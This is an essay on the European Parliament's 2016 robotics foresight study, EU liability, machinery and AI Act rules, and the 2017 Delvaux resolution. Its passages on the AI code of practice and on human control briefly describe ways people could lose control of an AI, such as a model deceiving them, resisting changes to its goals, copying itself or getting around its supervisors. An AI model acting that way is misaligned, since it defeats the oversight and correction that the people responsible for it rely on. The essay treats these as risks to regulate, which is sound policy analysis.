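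Van Woensel and Joseph write that foresight helps people feel more comfortable with uncertainty, because they know better what kinds of consequences to prepare for. But a story like this one should perhaps unsettle a committee, since it shows a good product causing a problem that no safety test would reveal.

### Questions from the February workshop

At the second workshop, participants used the four scenarios to raise questions about life with these machines, including some about robot empathy. Care homes were already using a simple form of it in Paro, a furry robotic seal that responds to touch and that staff use to calm people with dementia. Its defenders say that patients enjoy it and that a real animal could bite or would need feeding. Critics object that the comfort relies on a kind of deception, since the seal feels nothing for the person stroking it.

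The deception may matter less than what other people do because of it. If a daughter sees that her mother is content with the robot seal, she may visit on Sundays instead of every other day. The maker of a talking robot can also exploit people's sympathy, for instance by having the robot sound hurt when the family tries to cancel the subscription.

**Robot rights** raise a different issue, because the robot might be the one that needs protection. The most direct argument for them would be that robots can suffer, but in 2016 there was little reason to think that any could. Another argument draws on Immanuel Kant's view that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people as well. Kate Darling, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has applied similar reasoning to robots that people treat as companions. On this view, a parliament could, for children's sake,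 forbid them to torture a robotic dog, even if the dog has no inner life. However, there is little evidence that cruelty to robots makes people crueller, and the argument protects only robots that look or behave enough like animals, so it wouldn't cover a warehouse robot.

An AI system that disagrees with a doctor challenges the **doctor's authority**. Suppose that a doctor makes a certain yes-or-no diagnosis correctly 90% of the time and an AI does so 95% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, the AI will be right and the doctor wrong in 95, and the doctor right and the AI wrong in 45. A doctor who always insists on her own opinion will therefore be wrong in about 68% of their disagreements. If she always defers to the AI, she will do better on average, but she will give up a correct diagnosis in 45 cases, and it's hard to see what she still contributes to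 the diagnosis.

Incentives will probably push the doctor towards deferring to the AI. If the patient dies after she follows it, she can say that she took the best advice available, but if she overruled it, she has to explain herself to a court. Courts judge doctors partly by what a competent colleague would have done, so once most colleagues follow the AI, overruling it will start to look like negligence, even if no law has transferred the doctor's authority to the machine.

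Doctors haven't deferred to machines so easily in practice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose patients from written case descriptions. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual reference sources. The model alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Written cases leave out much of medicine, such as noticing that a patient is hiding something. Still, the trial suggests that doctors can lose accuracy by trusting a machine too little, a risk that is easy to miss if the workshop's question is read as a warning about trusting it too much.

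Participants also asked about **products that keep learning** after purchase, and whose algorithms might "evolve in an undesirable way". Unlike an ordinary product, whose faults are already present when it leaves the factory, a learning product can pass every test there and acquire a fault later from its surroundings or its users. About five weeks after the workshop, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

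Microsoft could easily withdraw Tay because the chatbot ran on the company's own computers and its posts were public. Household robots would be harder to manage. If each one learns separately, a manufacturer that has sold 10,000 of them soon has 10,000 slightly different products, and inspecting a few dozen reveals little about the rest. If they share what they learn, the manufacturer has only one product to inspect, but harmful behaviour learned by one robot can spread to all the others overnight.

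It also isn't obvious who decides what counts as undesirable. If a robot vacuum cleaner learns to avoid the bedroom because its owner shouts at it there, the owner may be satisfied, but not the owner's husband if he wanted the bedroom cleaned. A heating system that learns to keep a flat at 17 degrees may please the landlord who pays for the gas and annoy the tenant. In such cases the algorithm has no engineering fault, and the problem is that the people around it want different things.

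In the overall conclusions published when they announced the study, van Woensel and colleagues name the legal areas of accountability, liability, data ownership and privacy, and call for new safety rules for machines that operate close to people. A learning product that injures someone fits easily under several of these headings, but Pavel's lift and the daughter's Sunday visits are much harder to place.

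## From scenarios to EU law, and what became of the list

Mihalis Kritikos, the lawyer among the study's three editors, carried out its third phase inside the Parliament. He turned the legally relevant concerns from the scenarios and workshops into the list of committees and laws, and added questions that involved several committees.

The invented story of Pavel, a disabled worker who can't get to his office because the lift is broken, shows how this can work. An EU directive of 2000 on equal treatment at work obliges employers to take reasonable steps so that disabled people can do their jobs, unless the burden would be disproportionate. Pavel's case is therefore a matter for the employment committee, whose members can ask whether a court in 2050 would still expect an employer to insist on a working lift when nearly everyone else takes the stairs. Because the duty falls on Pavel's employer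 and not on the building manager, the story also raises a question about building rules, which are mostly national.

This procedure does not address the case of the daughter who visits her mother less often because of the robot seal, since no directive covers family visits.

### Two kinds of backcasting

Energy researchers in North America developed backcasting in the 1970s and 1980s, and one of them, John Robinson, named it in 1982. In a definition quoted by the consultancy The Cynefin Co, he contrasts asking which futures are likely with asking "how desirable futures can be obtained". In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) proposed the method for changes 20 to 100 years ahead, which would include the study's horizon of 2050.

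Suppose a parliament wants no one to die on Europe's roads in 2050 and believes this requires every car to drive itself. If cars last about 20 years, dealers have to sell the last car that needs a driver around 2030, and the rules for approving self-driving cars must be ready before then. If engineers say this is impossible, the parliament has to change the date or the goal. Robinson's method therefore produces a plan with deadlines and a test of whether the plan is feasible.

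Kritikos's starting points for backcasting included futures that nobody wanted. Some later writers on backcasting also allow this, so his use of the term isn't entirely unusual. But he produced a checklist without deadlines. Members couldn't use it to decide which law to change first, or to judge whether all the changes together would lead to a Europe that anyone would like.

This was probably the right choice for a parliament. Members from rival parties are unlikely to agree on an ideal Europe for 2050, but they can agree that driverless cars cause problems for a law that assumes a driver. The European Parliament's *Evidence for policy-making* describes checking scenarios against existing legislation as a kind of "stress testing". The comparison is with banks, whose supervisors calculate whether they would have enough capital left after a deep recession. That test has a clear result, but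 lawyers can disagree for years about whether a law has failed, and a judge may keep an old law workable by interpreting it broadly.

Lawyers haven't used such methods much. Šoltys (2026) still presented "legal futurology", which includes planning backwards and analysing scenarios, as a new framework for legal thinking.

### The seven areas

The policy briefing grouped the results under transport, trade and dual use, data protection, safety, health, energy and environment, and cross-cutting issues. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2016) hoped this would let the Parliament plan ahead instead of reacting to "some unforeseen event, accident or disaster".

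In **transport**, EU laws governed how authorities approve a new type of car, who may hold a driving licence, and what insurance a car needs. Driverless cars affect all three, but insurance may be the least affected, because the EU directive on motor insurance gives victims a direct claim against the insurer. Under German law, the registered keeper of a car is liable for most injuries it causes, even if nobody drove badly. If a driverless car hurts a child, the keeper's insurer would usually have to pay, and it could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The family wouldn't have to wait for that dispute to be settled.

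**Dual-use** goods, such as certain drones and thermal cameras, have both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a licence to send the listed ones out of the EU. The rules already applied to software and technical data sent electronically. This matters for robots because an update can give a machine new abilities after export, such as following a person. Customs officers can inspect the machine at the border, but they don't have a similar chance to inspect the update.

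**Data protection** law was changing when the study came out. The Parliament and the Council had adopted the General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, and it replaced a 1995 directive two years later. Both texts suit a company that collects data from its customers better than a robot that films whoever is in the room. The robot may film guests who haven't seen the terms its owner accepted on her phone.

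The central law under **safety** was the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Kritikos also listed the Low Voltage Directive of 2006, which set safety rules for electrical equipment, but Directive 2014/35/EU had already replaced it on 20 April 2016. The mistake did little harm, because the new directive kept the same safety objectives.

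In **health**, the rules for a machine depend largely on what its manufacturer says it is for. A robot sold to monitor a patient's heart condition is a medical device and needs the evidence and approval required for one, but a company may avoid those rules if it sells nearly the same robot as a companion that also reminds people to take their tablets.

**Energy and environment** included at least one concern that EU law had already partly addressed. Van Woensel and McCormack thought governments would have to require equipment to shut itself down when not in use. Since 2013, EU rules had required many household and office appliances to switch themselves to standby.

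The cross-cutting group was for matters such as liability, which come up in every area. These are awkward for the Parliament because it divides its work among committees, and members can approve a definition of "robot" for cars that is useless for hospitals.

Companies that want to sell such machines have a similar problem. In *Towards Comprehensive Legislative Requirements for Cyber Physical Systems Testing*, Nguyen, Knockaert and colleagues (2024) set out to bring together the EU's legal requirements for testing these machines, and acknowledge that the procedures for entering the European market can be daunting.

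### General recommendations, and concerns left outside the law

Kritikos also made some general recommendations: a legal definition of smart autonomous robots, a strategy for analysing risks across sectors, and a non-binding code of conduct for the whole EU.

How the law defines a robot determines who has extra duties. If the definition requires the ability to learn, a manufacturer can avoid those duties by switching off learning before the sale. This might improve safety, but it would also leave a dangerous robot with fixed software outside the rules. Members made a similar request for common definitions in the 2017 resolution, according to the summary on Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's files. The EU's later AI Act defines an "AI system" instead of a robot. Its definition requires some autonomy but treats the ability to adapt after deployment as optional, so a manufacturer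 can't escape it by switching off learning.

The case for a cross-sector risk strategy is that the same fault can occur in different sectors. If an obstacle sensor on warehouse robots fails to detect people in dark clothes, hospitals that use it on delivery robots need to know, but the authority that hears about a warehouse accident may not oversee hospitals.

A voluntary code is quick to write and easy to revise, but companies can ignore it. Van Woensel and Joseph count public calls for ethical guidelines for robot designers and users among the ideas the study inspired.

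The study also set apart concerns it considered beyond the reach of law, including one about cyborgs, people whose bodies are partly machine. It gave the same reason as for soft impacts in general, which was that harm, accountability and public concern are all disputed. The daughter's visits fit this description. Her mother may be happy, the seal's manufacturer did not lie, and most people would resent an official asking how often they see their parents.

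This reasonably describes what a legislature could do in 2016, but the boundary between public and private matters moves. In January 2018 the British government gave a minister responsibility for loneliness, which many people would have called a private matter a few years earlier. No law about visits followed, and probably none should. But governments can still pay for lunch clubs or buses, and a list organised around legislation is a poor place to look for such measures.

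### The listed laws since 2016

The EU has since replaced four of the main laws on the list and amended another.

| Subject | Law in June 2016 | Present or coming law | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Directive 85/374/EEC | Directive (EU) 2024/2853 | 9 December 2026, for products that reach the market after that date |
| Dual-use exports | Regulation (EC) 428/2009 | Regulation (EU) 2021/821 | 9 September 2021 |
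| Medical devices | Directives 90/385/EEC and 93/42/EEC | Regulation (EU) 2017/745 | 26 May 2021, with a longer transition for many older devices |
| Vehicle approval | Directive 2007/46/EC | Regulation (EU) 2018/858 | 1 September 2020 |
| Motor insurance | Directive 2009/103/EC | The same directive, amended by Directive (EU) 2021/2118 | 23 December 2023 |

The history of the individual laws makes this result less impressive for the list. The Commission had proposed the new rules on medical devices in 2012, after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on them in May 2016, the month before the study came out. The Commission had proposed the new vehicle approval rules in January 2016, after Volkswagen cheated in emissions tests. The change to motor insurance stems in large part from a court case about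 a Slovenian farm worker who was knocked off a ladder by a tractor and trailer. The judges interpreted the "use" of a vehicle broadly, so legislators wanted to define the term.

Robots prompted none of these revisions. EU product laws tend to be revised every decade or two, so someone who had picked five of them at random in 2016 might have predicted the revisions nearly as well. The briefing was meant to help legislators act before a disaster, but in the scandals over implants and diesel engines they were reacting to one.

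Product liability is the better case for the list's influence, because software and automation were among the main reasons for reform. But the Commission had its own reasons for starting the review. In slides about it, the Commission says that nobody had formally evaluated the 1985 directive since its adoption, and that its 2015 digital strategy had already called for legal certainty about liability for connected devices.

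A later European Commission staff document on liability and new technologies cites a resolution, apparently the one on robotics, in which the Parliament called for updated liability rules. This links the study to the Commission's work indirectly, since members cited the study in their resolution and officials cited the resolution among several reasons for looking at the law again. These citations do not show that the study changed the directive. Van Woensel and Joseph had every reason to mention a success, but they name no law that resulted from the study.

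It may be unfair to expect more. Ahern (2025), a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, warns against assuming that foresight immediately and inevitably leads to new regulation. In her view, its first benefit may be that a government directs money and expertise to a technology while it is still new.

Industrial robots also have their own safety law, the Machinery Directive, and its revision had more to do with them. The Parliament and the Council adopted the directive on 17 May 2006, in a line of legislation that the European Commission traces back to 1989. Technopolis, the consultancy that had worked on the study, was soon hired to assess this directive too, and its *Evaluation of Directive 2006/42/EC on Machinery* (2017) examined how far the law was still fit for purpose. The consultancy may have carried some of its thinking about robots from one project to the other, but a shared contractor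 is weak evidence of that.

In April 2021 the Commission proposed a replacement as part of a wider package on AI (Ragonnaud, 2022). *Auswirkung der neuen gesetzlichen und normativen Regelungen auf Industrieroboter-Systeme* (Malisa and Reiff-Stephan, 2025) reports that the resulting Machinery Regulation binds manufacturers from 20 January 2027. It requires them to protect control systems against accidental or intentional corruption, and standards bodies now have to work out what this means in practice, as Stein and Sonnenburg (2025) point out in *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*. This is probably more useful than quantum cryptography against hackers who reach machinery through an office computer, a concern raised in the scan.

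### A lawnmower that keeps learning

Participants in the February workshop asked about products whose algorithms "evolve in an undesirable way" after purchase. Three years later, in *Artificial Intelligence ante portas*, Kritikos (2019) still thought that the law had difficulty dealing with self-learning machines whose workings people can't inspect.

A man buys a robot lawnmower in April 2026. It stops whenever it touches something, which is safe but annoying because his garden is full of fallen pears. Each time it stops he presses "continue", and the software learns to stop less often for small, soft objects. In August his neighbour is weeding along the edge of the lawn, and the mower cuts her hand.

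Under the 1985 directive, the neighbour has to prove her injury, a defect in the mower, and that the defect caused the injury, but she doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can then escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the mower into circulation. Its lawyers will say that the mower stopped for everything when it left the factory and later learned from the pears not to.

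Her lawyer can reasonably reply that the mower was defective from the beginning, because a mower that can learn to ignore a hand is dangerous even before it does. A court might well accept this, but she would have to prove how the mower learned, and the evidence may be on the manufacturer's computers.

If the man buys the same mower in April 2027, Directive 2024/2853 applies, assuming his country has written it into national law by the deadline of 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product. When deciding whether the mower was as safe as people are entitled to expect, the court must consider the effect of the mower's ability to keep learning. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

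The manufacturer also loses most of its old defence that the defect came later. It can't use that defence if the defect is due to software still under its control, or to its failure to supply an update needed for safety. This fits the way such products work, because a company that can change a mower's behaviour after selling it still has some control over it.

The new rules also make it easier for the neighbour to prove her case. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the mower was defective. The court can also presume that the mower was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely.

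The owner's part in the accident doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes her, because she didn't press the button. If the mower had cut the owner's hand instead, the court could reduce his compensation because he was careless.

A surviving defence could matter a great deal for learning products. A manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control, though member states have some freedom to exclude this defence. Everyone in the industry knows that learning software can acquire bad habits, but it may be impossible to discover a particular habit in advance. It isn't clear whether courts will decide that knowing the general risk is enough to rule out the defence. If the particular habit must have been discoverable, manufacturers could escape liability in the cases that worried the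 workshop.

Courts may still be applying the old directive's 1985 rules to mowers in 2036, because an injured person can generally bring a claim within ten years of the product's entry into circulation. Two neighbours who bought identical mowers a few months apart could therefore have quite different chances in court.

The Machinery Regulation applies to the same mower before anyone is hurt. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, regards the Regulation's treatment of robot autonomy and self-evolving behaviour as a central feature. Before selling the mower, the manufacturer has to consider how its behaviour is meant to develop. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and area of movement, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. These rules would keep the mower on the lawn, but the neighbour's hand was there too, so the manufacturer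 must also ensure that repeatedly pressing "continue" cannot switch off a basic safety function.

A robot vacuum cleaner would be treated differently, because machinery law generally excludes household appliances covered by other safety laws. In documents on the reform, the European Commission notes that the old exclusion needed attention for products with Wi-Fi. Adding Wi-Fi moved an appliance from the low voltage directive to the radio equipment directive, and the exclusion mentioned only the low voltage directive. A manufacturer could therefore be unsure whether a cleaner with Wi-Fi counted as machinery. The new regulation excludes household appliances covered by either directive.

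Liability law still leaves out most soft impacts. The new directive covers death, injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, damage to private property, and the loss of personal files. A tenant whose heating has learned to keep the flat at 17 degrees cannot claim under it merely for being cold and annoyed.

### AI without a machine

The study's list of laws to review could not include a general law on AI, because the EU had none in June 2016. The Commission proposed one only in April 2021, in the same package as the machinery rules. That draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which are AI models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as the ones behind chatbots. The Parliament and the Council added those duties during negotiations that continued well after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Expert drafters missed, or at least postponed, the issue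 nineteen months before ChatGPT's release made it unavoidable, so it is hard to blame anyone for not listing it in 2016.

The AI Act's duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Some exceptions apply to open models.

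The Act places further duties on providers of the most capable models because it treats such models as a possible "systemic risk", one that could affect the whole EU market. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The provider must then test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

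These duties depend on what the model can do and how much computing went into it, not on whether it controls anything physical. An engineer who connects a model to a robot arm may also have to comply with machinery law, but the developer already had duties while the model was running in a data centre.

The Act gives little detail on how to assess such risks, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Under its safety chapter, providers must assess loss of control as a systemic risk, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The drafters mention several ways people could lose control, such as when a model deceives them, resists changes to its goals, or copies itself.

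This is a much larger problem than the lawnmower, whose owner can take out the battery. If people can't shut a model down, a right to compensation won't help them do it, and the damage could exceed what any company can pay. So the code deals mostly with what a provider does before and during use. The provider sets levels of risk in advance, tests how close the model has come to them, and may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

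A weakness is that the provider sets those levels and makes the first judgement. It has to explain both to the Commission's AI Office, but the officials start from the company's account of a model that its engineers know far better than they do. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which gives them some reason to be candid.

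Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it, so it must show the Commission in some other way that it is meeting the same duties.

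## The robotics resolution of 2017 and its warning about superior AI

Mady Delvaux included a single sentence about loss of control in the first draft of the Parliament's robotics resolution, but her colleagues later removed most of it. Companies now have to assess this risk under the EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models, which came nine years after the draft.

The sentence was a recital. A resolution of this kind opens with dozens of recitals, each beginning with "whereas", which give the reasons for the numbered requests that follow. Recitals don't call for any action, so members can easily accept them. When members insist on changing one, it is a fair sign that they didn't want to endorse the original wording.

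Delvaux's draft of 31 May 2016 came after the foresight study's workshops but before the study itself. Other members proposed changes in the autumn, the first 132 of which are in the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), dated 26 October. The Legal Affairs Committee approved its version on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017) presented this version on 27 January, and the full Parliament adopted it with some further changes on 16 February.

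### Recital I

In recital I of her draft, Delvaux wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". Unless people prepared for this, it could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation", and perhaps humanity's ability to decide its own future and "to ensure the survival of the species". The recital covers general AI, loss of control and long-term risk, in the order in which one might lead to the next.

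She hedged every step of the warning. She wrote that AI might overtake people, that this would be dangerous only if nobody had prepared for it, and that the resulting loss of control could "perhaps" threaten human survival. Someone who thought the risk was quite small could have agreed with this.

Delvaux's estimate of "a few decades" was close to what some researchers expected. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of AI experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was an even chance by some time between 2040 and 2050, and respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three. Fewer than a third of those contacted replied, and some had attended conferences on the subject, so the survey probably overstates how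 worried the field was.

The recital's more serious weakness was that she did almost nothing to act on it. She warned of what could happen if people failed to prepare, yet hardly any of her requests would have prepared them. She asked for a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance and an agency to monitor the field. Her definition of a smart robot required a "physical support", so most of these rules wouldn't have covered an AI in a data centre, even though the superior AI in her recital would most likely have been of that kind. Her explanatory statement at the end of the draft discussed safety, privacy and dignity, but not superior AI.

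Two of her proposals come a little closer to addressing the warning in recital I. She wanted the Commission to update the law, but only once engineers could build robots with more autonomy than anyone could reasonably predict in 2016. She also attached a model licence under which designers were to build in "kill switches", but the recital was about a situation in which people might no longer be able to rely on one.

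### Five amendments

Members proposed five changes to recital I. Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, all from the liberal group, wanted to delete the recital. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, kept the statement that AI could surpass people within a few decades but removed everything about control and survival. The English version of his amendment breaks off after "in a manner", probably because he wrote it in German.

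The other three amendments kept the warning. Angel Dzhambazki of Bulgaria replaced "prepared for" with "closely monitored", which named something a government could do, but he also moved the danger to "some future point". Notis Marias of Greece added that AI might surpass people only "to some degree". Delvaux's own amendment, the fifth, changed only "within the space of a few decades" to "in a long-term perspective".

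The committee combined Delvaux's amendment, which made the date vaguer but kept the warning, with Voss's, which cut the warning but kept the reference to a few decades. The resulting recital was weaker than either proposal and kept only the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". The English text had shrunk from 63 words to 16. The full Parliament changed only its letter, and it became recital P of the resolution.

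The members gave no reasons for these amendments, but there is a reasonable case for the cut. Members were asking for civil law on robots foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, and no rule about damages could have dealt with a threat to the species. A line about extinction might also have made the rest easier to ridicule. Schaake and her two colleagues seem to have wanted a more sober text in general, because they also tried to delete the opening recital about Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague. Their own new recital on machine learning raised discrimination and fair procedure, which were real problems in 2016.

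But the committee wasn't consistently sober, since it kept the references to Frankenstein's monster and the Golem while cutting the warning about real machines. The cut also removed the words "if not prepared for", the only part of the recital that suggested anyone should act. Readers of the adopted version alone can't tell whether members regarded superior AI as a danger or as good news.

Delvaux had balanced her warning with a promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term. Three members, including Delvaux herself, proposed deleting this as well. The committee dropped it, so the resolution contains neither the draft's most optimistic prediction nor its most pessimistic one.

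### Control without the reason for it

Members removed the warning about control but also added demands for human control. In the resolution, the European Parliament considers it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Delvaux's draft contained no demand this strong, but the committees that gave opinions on it had asked for something similar. Members of the civil liberties committee wanted robots to obey people and remain under their control, and the employment committee called for designs that ensure human control and let people reverse what a robot has done.

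Without the reason, though, it is hard to tell what sort of control members had in mind. Max Andersson, a Swedish Green, proposed the recital that asks for "human control and verification" in automated decisions. For example, a bank employee might be able to overrule a computer's refusal of a loan. In the part on medical robots, members insisted that a human surgeon must always make the final decision to operate. Both rules are sensible for machines that wait for an answer, but they don't help much if a system can act faster than its supervisors can check, or has learned to get around them. Read literally, "at all times" covers such a system too, but members didn't ask anyone to find out how to keep that guarantee.

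On research, the adopted text goes further than the draft. Delvaux had asked for programmes with a "short-term verification" of results, to identify the real risks of these technologies. The final version calls for research into their "possible long-term risks and opportunities", and for a public dialogue on the consequences as soon as possible. This is the closest the final text comes to calling for preparation, but the request is very broad. Members also use "long-term" elsewhere in the resolution to describe job market trends, so a research funder could have met the request by funding work on an economic topic such as pensions.

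Members also dropped the request to update the law for robots more autonomous than anyone could predict. They kept a footnote with the laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories, including the later one that a robot may not harm humanity. That law is the only explicit mention of harm to humanity as a whole in the adopted text, and according to a recital, Asimov's laws cannot be converted into machine code.

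### What members took from the study

The first trace of the foresight study is in recital H of the draft, next to the warning. Delvaux wrote there that the "soft impacts" (the quotation marks are hers) on human dignity may be hard to estimate but still need attention when robots replace human care. Few politicians used this term, and the most likely explanation is that Delvaux or someone on her staff had heard it from the foresight unit while the study was still in progress.

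It didn't survive the amendments to recital H. Of the eight proposed, the committee chose most of Andersson's, which said that developers can and should design robots and AI to preserve people's dignity and autonomy, but left out the half that still mentioned soft impacts. This changes the meaning more than it may seem to, because better design doesn't necessarily prevent soft impacts. For example, a more comforting robot seal might lead the daughter to visit even less often.

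Other parts of the resolution kept some of the substance. Members wrote that replacing people with robots could "dehumanise caring practices", and they asked for special attention to the emotional attachment that children, older people and people with disabilities may form to robots.

A second trace of the study is the term "cyber-physical system", which Delvaux had not used in her draft. In an opinion of 14 October, printed with the version that Delvaux presented in January, the environment committee defined such systems as "network computers, robots, and artificial intelligence that interact with the physical world". Ádám Kósa, a Hungarian member, proposed a very similar definition in an amendment. Engineers usually define the term more broadly, as any close combination of computing with physical processes, with or without a robot or AI, so both definitions probably come from the study.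 Delvaux's committee adopted neither, but the final resolution asks the Commission to propose a common definition of cyber-physical systems and uses the term in passages on implants and electricity grids.

Kósa, who is deaf, also led the employment committee's work on the resolution. In its opinion of November 2016, the committee addressed a situation very close to the invented case of Pavel, who preferred his wheelchair to a motorised suit. It insisted that nobody should suffer at work, in education or in health care for rejecting an implant, a prosthesis or an extension to the body. It also worried that enhancement might change the meaning of "disability", one of the concepts the January workshop had expected to become unsettled. In the adopted text, members call for equal access to such devices, which would have helped Marta, but not for protection for people who, like Pavel, would rather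 do without them.

The most direct evidence is in the resolution. According to recital W, the Scientific Foresight Unit helped to draw up the Charter on Robotics, an annex that contains a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. Nearly all of this charter was already in the draft of 31 May, so if the recital is right, the unit's staff must have helped before the study came out. This is good evidence that the staff had influence, but weaker evidence that the study did, because officials can help to draft a code without relying on a horizon scan or four scenarios.

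Neither the recital about the unit nor the citation of the study is in the committee's version of 27 January, so both were added during the last three weeks. By then the wording on liability, robots and control was almost complete.

Similar wording in these texts is often a misleading sign of borrowing. The claim that 90% of jobs would require digital skills by 2020 appears in the draft, the adopted text and an article by the study's staff. Delvaux attributed it to the Commission, and her draft was older than the article, so the claim in all three probably came from the same forecast.

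The code of conduct is a more important example. The study recommended a voluntary code for the whole EU, and the charter contains one. But the code's four principles (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) are the ones Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard in medical ethics in 1979, so a committee could have arrived at them without STOA's help.

Delvaux asked for a definition of "smart autonomous robots", and the study's general recommendations, published a few weeks later, include one too. Mihalis Kritikos was writing his part of the study for her committee at the same time and in the same institution, so he may have suggested the idea to her or taken it from her draft.

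Members could also have taken their passage on human control from other researchers. The members wrote that people and robots need "predictability and directability" to work together. The study's staff also wrote that people must be able to predict a machine to control it, but Gary Klein and colleagues had already set out both requirements in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), a well-known article on how people work with automated systems.

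Kritikos's list of laws to review included the Product Liability Directive but gave no reason to prefer one liability rule to another. Delvaux had already concluded that the directive wouldn't cover harm from robots that learn, and she wanted strict liability, under which a victim has to show only the damage and what caused it. The adopted text leaves the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which would put the burden on whoever is best able to reduce the risk.

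Delvaux's draft probably had at least one other source, the *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* (2014) from the EU-funded research project RoboLaw. The guidelines have chapters on self-driving cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots, and the draft has headings for much the same four subjects, plus drones. It has no headings for farming, manufacturing or energy, which were three of the study's seven areas. Delvaux's working group had met since January 2015 and, by her account, had consulted experts from very diverse backgrounds and used their contributions.

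In 2017, Van Woensel and Joseph also credited the study with inspiring public talk of a robot tax. Delvaux didn't propose one in May 2016, but she did suggest that companies should report how many smart robots they used, what they saved in social security contributions and how much of their revenue came from robotics and AI. A government would need roughly these figures to levy such a tax. In October, the Greek member Eleftherios Synadinos suggested considering a tax on robots' work or a fee for using them, to retrain people who had lost their jobs. The committee accepted this, along with a proposal to debate a general basic income, but the full Parliament rejected both.

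The day after that vote, the news site Quartz published an interview in which Bill Gates called for taxing robots that take people's jobs. It made headlines around the world. Participants at STOA's workshops had also worried about jobs, and some of their concern may have reached Delvaux. But Gates was a much more famous source for the public debate, and the idea of taxing machines is much older than both the workshops and his interview.

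The evidence shows only that the unit helped with the charter, gave Delvaux a phrase that the committee removed, and gave other committees a term that stayed. Nothing in these texts connects the study with the appearance of recital I in the draft or with its removal.

### Electronic persons

Robots' legal status attracted far more attention than the warning. Members proposed 14 amendments to the two recitals about it and five to the warning, and newspapers also wrote mostly about legal status.

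The proposal was one of several options that Delvaux wanted the Commission to study. The most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to pay for damage they caused. Because a robot would need money to do this, she linked the proposal to another option, a compensation fund that could receive investments, donations and payments for the robot's services.

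Another option would have let manufacturers and owners who had paid into a fund limit their liability, so that victims of property damage could claim only up to the amount in it. If the fund for a farm robot contained €10,000 and the robot destroyed a greenhouse worth €30,000, the greenhouse's owner would lose €20,000, even if the manufacturer could easily afford to pay. The limit would not have applied to injuries.

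Delvaux also suggested in the draft that the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsibility other people should bear for it. This would have given companies an incentive to make robots that were harder to supervise, since they might then be less liable for them.

Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, objected to electronic personhood in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, an October 2016 study that JURI had also commissioned. Supporters often compared robots with companies, which are legal persons although they aren't human. Nevejans replied that a company can act only through people. If a robot also has people behind it, she argued, the law can hold them responsible directly. If it doesn't, the law would have to treat a thing without will or consciousness as if it could run its own affairs. She also feared that giving machines the status of persons would lower people to the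 level of machines.

In the final version, members reversed one of Delvaux's rules. The greater a robot's capacity to learn and the longer its training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be, and for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". This is better for victims, though it isn't obvious who the trainer is. The trainer of the mower that learned to ignore fallen pears could be the company that wrote the software or the man who kept pressing "continue". Electronic personhood remained an option, but only "in the long run" and without any mention of robots' rights.

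The dispute over legal personhood for robots continued in April 2018, when 156 experts from 14 European countries, including Nevejans and Noel Sharkey, sent an open letter to the Commission. They argued that the idea rested on an exaggerated view of what robots could do, which they blamed partly on science fiction. They also objected to three possible models for it. Treating robots as natural persons would give them human rights, such as the right to dignity or fair pay. The company model and the Anglo-American trust both need a human in charge, so neither would solve the problem of a robot that nobody is responsible for. Sharkey told *Politico* that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines.

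Supporters answered, in the same article, that nobody wanted robots to marry or have human rights. They said the status would only put robots on a par with companies, as a practical way of paying victims. Delvaux said she wasn't sure the status was a good idea, but she had become more convinced that existing law couldn't cope with machines that learn.

The critics had the better argument. Compulsory insurance, which members had also listed as an option, can compensate victims without creating a new kind of legal person.

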